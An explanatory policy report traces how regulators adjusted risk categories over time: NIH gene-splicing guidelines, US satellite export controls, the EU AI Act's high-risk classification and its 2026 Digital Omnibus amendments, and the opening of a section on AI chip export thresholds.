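In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA work, scientists cut a piece of DNA from one organism and insert it into the cells of another, often a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, and within a year some worried that it might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. A committee under Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming most of the work under safeguards.

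The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that NIH prohibited some experiments and assigned every other type a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment.

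The physical containment levels, P1 to P4, set requirements for the laboratory. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory to keep material from drifting out. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3, depended on the organism used. At EK1, researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, they weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients found only in the laboratory, and they had to give NIH data on how well it survived.

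The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, several of which would have covered private industry, but none reached the floor of either house. Some cities acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor studied the question. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

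### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

The argument for loosening the rules began with the K-12 strain of E. coli. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH held separate meetings on the risks of experiments with viruses and plant pathogens. In December 1978, after a public hearing and 170 written responses, it lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous.

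NIH adopted its formal plan for experiments to assess the risks only in September 1979. The first relaxation therefore seems to have rested mostly on expert judgement, and later ones could draw more on tests that NIH paid for. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the steps that followed:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered physical containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used. Many researchers no longer had to report details to NIH and notified only a local safety committee.
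- In November 1980 it lowered containment for further kinds of host cell.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether.

Within five years, NIH had released most of the work that the original guidelines covered.

The safety record also provided evidence. Talbot, a senior NIH official, wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any actual hazard. Researchers had done much of that work under containment, so the record alone is limited evidence that it would have been safe without containment. But NIH had loosened the rules repeatedly since 1978, so each period without an accident tested weaker precautions than the last.

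NIH stopped short of abolishing the rules. In April 1981 the scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed. In February 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which recommended changes to NIH, voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The guidelines also expanded as the technique found new uses. A Federal Register notice (1994) describes new appendices on containing genetically engineered plants and animals, which the earlier guidelines had not addressed in detail.

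### Satellites become weapons again

Commercial satellites had been on the munitions list for most of the period since 1976, and presidents moved some communications satellites to Commerce Department control in 1992 and others in 1996. The politics changed after two failures, in 1995 and 1996, of Chinese rockets that American companies were using to launch satellites. Engineers from Hughes and Loral helped investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), critics said the engineers' expertise could help China build more accurate and reliable ballistic missiles, and at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to US security.

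The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for items on the munitions list. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the companies' satellite licences did not cover. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser controls on satellites.

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1999, *Public Law 105-261*, which moved all satellites back to the munitions list from 15 March 1999, along with their fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. For launches outside NATO and other close allies, the Defense Department had to monitor every stage at the exporter's expense. Companies also needed a State Department licence to join any investigation of a failed launch. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) notes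 that this last requirement had long been in its regulations. The part of the act that addressed the actual incident was therefore mostly old law, while the reclassification went far beyond the incident and covered scientific and research satellites too.

The act also took away the president's power to move satellites off the list. The Departments of Defense and State told Congress in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that satellites and related items were the only dual-use (civilian and military) goods that the law required the government to treat as weapons. No other space-faring nation controlled all commercial satellites that way. The departments concluded that communications satellites without classified components, and imaging satellites below certain performance thresholds, no longer gave the US a military edge. Foreign firms sold equivalents,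 and when buyers avoided American parts, the US government knew less about what other countries were building.

The departments proposed keeping these satellites under Commerce's controls because a country with little experience in space could use them for basic military communications, imaging and jamming. Opponents thought the proposal too risky. The Space Foundation's *Congressional Hearing Report* (2012) records warnings that February, at a House hearing, that the exemptions for spare parts would make diversion easier, and calls for Congress to remember the Loral case.

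Congress returned the decision to the president in January 2013, and most of the new rules took effect in November 2014. In the Federal Register (2014), the State Department sorted satellites by capability, so it refused to release any just because its use was commercial and turned down a request to exempt amateur satellites. Satellites still could not be exported to China. Under the ordinary rules, a foreign product with 25 percent or less controlled American content could go to China without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) excluded satellites from this allowance, so a single controlled American part still brought a foreign satellite under US law.

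### How much market share did the US lose?

Supporters of the 2014 reform argued that treating satellites as weapons had driven customers to Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeats a 2007 finding that the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. SatNews (2009) reported that the head of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, had told Congress that the American share of the export market dropped from about 70 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The Space Review reported a drop from 83 to 50 percent but added that export rules were not the only cause.

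Hoffner disputes the inference. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, even though satellites were still on the munitions list. The dot-com collapse had bankrupted several satellite companies in the years when the share fell furthest. Since 2002, European firms had advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning built without American parts. By 2013 the leading seller had dropped them, and State Department investigators had found that its most profitable model had contained American components.

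He also notes that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, at least three years after a typical order. The low share of 2002–05 therefore reflects orders from around 1999 to 2002, just after Congress tightened the rules, and the reformers' account explains it as well as the dot-com crash does. The recovery is harder for the reformers to explain, because customers placed those orders while the munitions controls were in full force. Hoffner's claim that satellites had escaped munitions control for only three years before 1999 is weaker, because it leaves out the 1992 transfer.

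The survey evidence is stronger for smaller harms. In the 2014 assessment, 995 of 3,780 organizations had exported space goods or services under the controls, and about a third of those reported losing sales. They estimated their losses at between $988 million and $2 billion over four years, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. These figures came from companies that disliked the rules, and nobody checked whether each sale would have gone through otherwise. But the complaints were often specific. One firm refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not work out whether they were covered, and a university lost its chance to launch student payloads on foreign rockets. American exporters evidently lost some business because of the controls, but the evidence does not show that the controls caused the fall in market share.

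### Who could change the rule

Foreign availability mattered more in some of these decisions than in others. In 1996 Clinton barred encryption companies from using it as a legal argument, and his administration freed most encryption products three years later. For satellites, foreign availability was among the main reasons the Defense and State Departments gave for reform. It hardly mattered for gene splicing, because NIH wanted to prevent accidents in American laboratories, not to keep the technique from spreading abroad.

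How quickly the rules were corrected depended largely on who could change them. From December 1978 anyone could propose a change to the gene-splicing guidelines, and NIH revised them about every three months over the next few years. Clinton and the Commerce Department could loosen encryption controls without a vote in Congress. Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by law, so reversing that took a study by two departments, a new act and two sets of regulations, and satellites stayed on the list for more than 15 years.

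The 2014 satellite rules set a size threshold that could also become outdated. The State Department kept imaging satellites on the munitions list if their aperture, the opening that gathers light, was larger than 0.35 metres. Companies had asked for a higher limit to match what foreign firms already sold. The department declined but promised to review the controls on these satellites within six months.

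## The EU's list of high-risk uses, 2021 to 2024

Unlike the American categories for computers, encryption and satellites, the European Union's high-risk category for AI depends largely on what people use a system for. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The text then went through the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament, which had equal standing with the Council according to the parliamentary briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It kept the Commission's basic design but changed the list of uses and added a way for companies to declare a listed system not high-risk.

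### Regulated products and listed uses

Under the proposal, a system was high-risk if it was a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law already required an outside body to assess that product before sale. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, counts 20 product laws in the final Act's Annex I, including those on toys, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. The Commission proposed not to apply the AI requirements directly to cars and aircraft. Officials would only have to take them into account when writing further rules for those sectors.

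Because this part of the category depends on other laws, it can change without an amendment to the AI Act. If the EU stopped requiring outside assessment for some kind of machine, the AI components in it would no longer be high-risk.

A system could also be high-risk because its use was listed in Annex III. The version published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* listed 21 uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Seven were police uses. The list covered only specific uses within each area. Software for schools, for example, was included only if it helped decide admissions or assess students.

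The European Commission said Annex III listed a limited number of systems whose risks had already materialised or probably soon would. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this an abstract assessment, in which lawmakers judge whole classes of use in advance and leave providers to work out where their systems belong. Everything outside the banned and high-risk classes falls into a residual group, for which the Act mostly encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

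The Commission could add uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas and only if they posed at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It had to consider how many people used such systems, whether the systems had already caused harm, whether the people affected could opt out, and how reversible the outcome was. Widespread use was therefore a reason to regulate a system, although it had been a reason to release machines from the supercomputer controls.

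### What the label required

Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It had to manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, design the system so that people could oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before sale it had to assess whether the system complied and affix the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Listed systems also went into a public EU database. Organisations that used a high-risk system had lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, watching for problems and keeping logs.

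Providers did the assessment themselves for nearly all listed uses. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, needed an outside assessor. The Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that the field was changing fast and that expertise in auditing AI was just beginning to develop.

The Commission estimated that compliance would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. It estimated that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Suppliers of other systems had at most light duties, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine, so it mattered a good deal to a small company whether its product was classed as high-risk.

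### The list after the negotiations

In an early compromise text, the Council of the EU (2021) rewrote all of Article 6, which sets the classification rules, to clarify how those rules relate to the two annexes. It also updated Annex III, for instance by adding systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components.

The final Annex III, reprinted in *Annex I* by the civil liberties group Statewatch, keeps the eight areas but has 25 entries. New entries include pricing life and health insurance, influencing elections and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. Emotion recognition, which the proposal had listed only for police and border authorities, now counts as high-risk in most settings. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Some predictions of whether a particular person will offend also moved from the high-risk list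 to the banned uses, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes.

Lawmakers removed three uses from the list: police tools for detecting deepfakes, police tools for finding crime patterns in large data sets, and border authorities' systems for checking travel documents. They moved the boundary of the category even though these tools had not become ordinary in those three years.

The definition of AI changed too. The proposal defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems and "statistical approaches", and let the Commission update the list. The final Act instead defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This general definition is less likely to become outdated when a new technique appears, but it is harder to apply to simple software.

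The Commission's power to amend the list also grew. The proposal allowed it only to add uses, while the final Act also lets it change or remove them under certain conditions, and requires an annual review. The Commission can therefore loosen the category without the long legislative process that was needed for satellites.

### An exemption for minor tasks

In the 2021 text, every system with a listed use was high-risk, however small its role. Software that put job applications in alphabetical order could arguably have had the same duties as software that rejected applicants. Article 6(3) of the final Act deals with this over-inclusiveness. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if its purpose is to do at least one of the following:

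- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

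The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

Article 6(3) left it unclear whether a provider could also avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system was safe, because it starts from the general idea that a system should not pose a significant risk of harm and only then gives the four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, rejected this possibility. The guidelines treat the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of risk. On this reading, a hiring tool that ranks people accurately and without bias remains high-risk, because the exemption depends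 on the system's task and not on how well it performs it.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, which is an obvious weakness because the provider would also have to pay for compliance. Under the 2024 text, however, it must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale and enter the system in the EU database. Authorities can ask for the record, overrule the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. These requirements should prevent some of the "null compliance" seen in New York, but they do not catch a provider that never registers because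 it thinks its product is not on the list.

The Commission can add or change the conditions for exemption if there is reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if that is necessary to maintain the level of protection, and no amendment may lower that level overall. These rules make it easier to narrow the exemption than to widen it.

### Two tools for CVs

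Suppose one company sells employers a tool that puts every CV into the same layout, and another sells a tool that ranks the applicants. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives a six-step checklist for deciding whether tools like these are high-risk.

1. Is it an AI system? The ranking tool almost certainly is. A layout tool that only applies fixed formatting rules may not be, in which case the Act does not apply to it. Assume that it uses a language model to recognise the parts of a CV.
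2. What is its intended purpose? Both companies sell their tools to employers for handling job applications.
3. Is it part of a regulated product? Neither tool is.
4. Is its use on the list? Annex III covers recruitment, including analysing and filtering applications. Ranking clearly falls under this, and the Commission reads the entry broadly enough that the layout tool probably does too.
5. Does an exemption apply? The layout tool changes how information looks but not what anyone thinks of the applicant, so it can qualify as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The ranking tool evaluates people, which takes it outside all four conditions, and it also profiles them.
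6. Was the system on the market before the rules applied? If so, it may have no duties until its design changes significantly.

The draft guidelines have examples close to both. In the exempt example, a system extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission cites the condition for preparatory tasks but describes the task as a narrow procedural one, which suggests that the boundary between the two conditions is blurred, though the system is exempt under either. In the high-risk example, software scores candidates and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override it, but the scores are a primary input to their decision.

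Other examples show how much depends on small differences between products.

| System | Classification in the draft | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | The recruiter has set the criteria |
| Chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | It affects who can get the job |
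| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymous data | Exempt | It looks for patterns in finished decisions |
| Audits hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant improve their own CV | Not on the list | The applicant uses it, outside the employer's control |

The layout tool could lose its exemption through a modest update. If it began marking passages as "useful" or "less useful", it would be making the kind of value judgement that the Commission excludes from narrow procedural tasks. It could also lose the exemption if it were combined with the ranking tool, because the Commission assesses components as one system when they work together and materially influence a decision. This includes AI agents that act in linked steps. Without this rule, a provider could split a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts and claim an exemption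 for each.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are good evidence of how officials intend to apply the category, but a court could set its limits differently.

### Intended purpose and the general chatbot

The CV examples all depend on the Act's central test, the intended purpose, which the Commission took from product safety law. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. An authority can usually establish this by reading what the company has published, and the provider knows its duties before launch. The test suits a product that does one job. If a vendor advertises software for ranking job applicants, an authority can tell that it is on the list without studying the model.

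A manager can paste 40 CVs into a general chatbot, ask for the best five, and get much the same service as from dedicated ranking software, even if the chatbot's provider never mentioned hiring. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose, so the provider could argue that the manager's request was misuse and not its responsibility.

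The draft guidelines largely rule out this argument. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing contradict it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

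This approach has a sensible rationale, since a company that profits from selling a tool for every purpose should expect people to use it for any of them. But it stretches a definition based on what the provider intends to cover what the provider could have foreseen. It also makes the classification depend heavily on wording. Two chatbots built on the same model, with the same abilities, could be classified differently because one company was more careful in its documents and advertising.

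If a provider does exclude hiring clearly and consistently, responsibility can pass to the employer. The 2021 proposal's rule on changing a system's purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk. Under the final Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the provider's duties. The Council and Parliament added separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline notes, but those rules do not settle who is responsible for the manager's request.

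An employer would find the provider's duties very hard to carry out. Under the proposal, the technical documentation had to explain how developers had built and trained the system and where the training data came from, which a customer paying for a chatbot subscription is unlikely to know. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a vendor of ranking software leaves advertisements, contracts and possibly a database entry for an authority to find, while a manager using a chatbot may leave only a chat history. As general chatbots became common, far more people could perform a listed use than there were companies selling products for it, although the wording of Annex III had not changed.

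The draft does not settle whether a single request like the manager's is enough to change a system's intended purpose or whether the employer must adopt the practice more formally. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain from developer to user. By then, amendments had postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027.

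## The EU postpones and narrows its high-risk rules, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had set two years earlier. Six days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and gave providers another 16 months. It also gave makers of regulated products an extra year, changed which AI components in those products count as high-risk, and banned two more practices.

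### Eight months from proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of technical standards, which spell out how to meet the Act's general requirements. Once the Commission had confirmed that enough standards and other support existed, the rules would start six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for products. Without that confirmation, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

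The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, could not agree on Annex I, the list of regulated products. They reached a deal early on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

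In the final text, legislators dropped the trigger and, for legal certainty, turned the Commission's two latest possible dates into fixed ones. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, and the people who write the standards cannot affect when the rules begin to apply. But if the standards are late again, the rules will still be due to apply on those dates, and companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

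The AI Act took more than three years to pass, so eight months was quick. In the welfare cases that Hacker studied, opponents of a policy only had to block new laws and let the old one weaken. Here the high-risk rules would have taken effect automatically, so anyone who wanted to stop them needed a new law by the end of July.

### What the delay does to the category

| Rules | Start under the 2024 text | Start under the 2026 law |
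| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on sale and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also affects which systems the rules will ever cover, because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the start date can go on selling identical units afterwards without extra certification.

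A vendor could therefore launch a CV-ranking tool in October 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it did not change the design. Under the old date, this exemption covered only tools launched before August 2026. It probably helps software companies, which revise their products often, less than manufacturers whose equipment stays the same for a decade. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

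### Two missed deadlines for standards

Many of the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no figure for accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

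In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. They missed that deadline and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. In October they decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry before it went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an exceptional and temporary measure.

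The first result was EN 18286, on quality management, which covers the internal procedures a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its systems. The standard mainly supports a single article of the Act, and a company can follow it without learning how accurate or how fair a hiring tool has to be. CEN-CENELEC's July announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". The standard also carried no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

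No other harmonised standard for the Act existed that month. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. But the published ones include a standard on the skills of AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI, neither of which would help a provider much with the high-risk requirements. The risk management standard was still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comment in Germany in its catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026).

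The enquiry on EN 18286 was about to open in late October 2025, and the Commission listed the standard almost a year later. If the risk management standard takes as long, it would be ready around September 2027, less than three months before the rules for listed uses start. That would leave companies little time to adapt their products, even if nothing went wrong.

The legislators also blamed member states, which were late in appointing authorities and approving the bodies that assess products. Both delays were real, but providers could have complied without standards by working out for themselves what the Act required and documenting it. This would have cost more and risked an authority disagreeing with them. The missing standards are a good reason for some delay, but they did not make the old date impossible to meet.

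Committees outside the legislature write the standards that will settle much of what the high-risk label requires in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

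### A narrower "safety component"

Under the 2024 Act, part of a regulated product counted as a safety component if it had a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The Act did not define "safety function", and the legislators thought this might make the category cover more systems than the risks justified.

Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control is not a safety component. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, whatever its purpose.

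Suppose a building's lifts use three AI systems. One assigns passengers to cars to shorten the wait. Its purpose is efficiency, so it falls outside the definition of a safety component. Another stops the doors from closing on people, which is a safety function. The third adjusts the braking to make the ride smoother. Its purpose is comfort, but it remains a safety component because passengers could get hurt if it failed.

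The new definition probably removes fewer systems than its list of exclusions suggests, because it keeps the test of whether a system's failure would cause danger. It was already doubtful that the old wording covered much of what is now excluded, since a fault in the system that assigns passengers to cars, for example, would not have endangered anyone. The change mostly gives providers a firmer basis for leaving such systems out of the high-risk category.

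A separate amendment more clearly removes some products from the high-risk category. A product's AI no longer counts as high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This matters most for radio equipment, which includes many connected consumer devices.

The legislators did not change Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. But its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components of systems such as water and electricity supply, so the new definition of "safety component" applies there too.

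### Machines and other products under two laws

Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy both the AI Act and a product law. Both apply to products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, AI requirements have to come through the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission's proposal had not included this change, as its title named only two laws to amend and the Machinery Regulation was not one of them.

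An industrial robot with an AI safety component can still be high-risk, but its maker's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must first add those duties to the regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, so that they apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, such robots will be classed as high-risk but their makers will have no AI-specific duties. This could happen, since the Commission was late with its guidelines on classification.

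A more general provision covers the remaining Section A products. Where a product law already protects health, safety or rights at least as well as a duty in the AI Act, the Commission can limit that duty for those products, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The high-risk duties for a medical device or a lift therefore depend on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

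Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products. The Omnibus also clarifies that they keep this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if they apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the AI Act's requirements as well. The option is of little use until these exist.

### Registering exempt systems

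Under the 2024 Act, a provider that used Article 6(3) to declare a listed system not high-risk still had to enter it in the public EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement and have providers keep their reasoning on file in case an authority asked for it. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's two data-protection bodies advised keeping the registration requirement.

Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that they deleted the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of member states where the system is on sale.

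A journalist or researcher will still be able to find a hiring tool in the database and see which of the four conditions its provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, so the change mainly affects the public. The public would have lost more under the original proposal, because outsiders could not have distinguished an exempt system from one whose provider had ignored the law.

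### Guidelines still in draft

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow separately. The draft interprets Article 6(3) and the status of general chatbots fairly strictly, as its CV examples show. The Commission describes the examples as incomplete and says it may update them.

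According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July, and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. None seem to have appeared by early December. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to issue these guidelines, although it postponed nearly everything else in that part of the Act.

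The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification came out 12 days after the political agreement but two months before the amendments became law. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft already refers to the new dates. The final version will need to explain the new paragraphs on safety components, including how to tell a convenience feature from one whose failure is dangerous. National authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation.

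### New bans

The same law made the Act stricter on sexual content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent. The European Commission counts the two bans as one addition, which brings its total to nine prohibited practices.

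The ban on selling such systems covers both apps built for the purpose, often called "nudifiers", and general systems. A provider breaks the law if its system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Suitable measures include training a model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material.

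This test is more direct for general-purpose systems than the one in the high-risk rules. A chatbot's provider may avoid the high-risk category by consistently excluding hiring in its documents and marketing, but an exclusion in its terms of service is not enough to avoid this ban, because authorities will look at what the system can do and how well its safeguards work.

The legislators justified the ban by pointing to the "widespread use" of such systems since 2024. They tightened the rules because the technology had become cheap and common, the same reason the US government had loosened its rules on fast computers.

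The Act already required the provider of an ordinary AI system to help companies that turn it into a high-risk one, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. The Omnibus specifies what that help includes, such as technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, and makes refusal punishable by a fine. An employer that builds a hiring tool on another company's chatbot now has a better chance of getting the information it needs, but the provider can still avoid the duty by clearly ruling out changes that make its system high-risk.

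### Three views of the result

Supporters say the law makes the Act workable without changing its purpose. Parliament's press release on the agreement presented it as making compliance easier while keeping the main provisions intact. The transport partnership ERTICO called the result "more proportionate and innovation-friendly" in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Smaller companies gain the most, because the law extends simplified documentation and a lower ceiling on fines to firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

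Companies that wanted fewer duties can reasonably call the changes cosmetic. The list of high-risk uses is the same, and providers of listed systems will face the same requirements 16 months later than planned. Machine makers are formally exempt from most of the AI Act, but the Commission has to copy the substance of its requirements into the machinery regulation. The narrower definition of a safety component still includes anything whose failure could injure someone.

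The argument that the law weakens rights rests mostly on the delay. People whom software rejects for a job or a loan will wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection, and longer if the software was on sale before then. The law also relaxed a general duty already in force, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. Any provider or user of AI may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to correct bias. The 2024 Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The change could expose more people's data, but it could also help companies find discrimination they would otherwise miss.

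Supporters are right that most of the high-risk category survived. The new definitions permanently removed few systems from it, and the attempt to end registration failed. The critics' objection to the delay is harder to answer. European discrimination and data protection law still covers automated hiring until the rules apply, but the European Commission's own case for the AI Act is that existing law is insufficient for the problems AI creates, including the difficulty of finding out why a system rejected someone.

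## Export controls on AI chips, October 2022 to November 2026

American controls on AI chips rely on numerical thresholds much more than the EU's high-risk rules do. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell China any chip above a set performance level, much as they once needed one to sell it a supercomputer. Presidents raised the supercomputer threshold seven times, but the main threshold for AI chips has not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has instead changed the other measures it uses, which buyers the rules cover and how it handles licence applications. In November 2026 it also began to restrict the renting of computing power.

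### How to calculate a chip's TPP

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2024, can do 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

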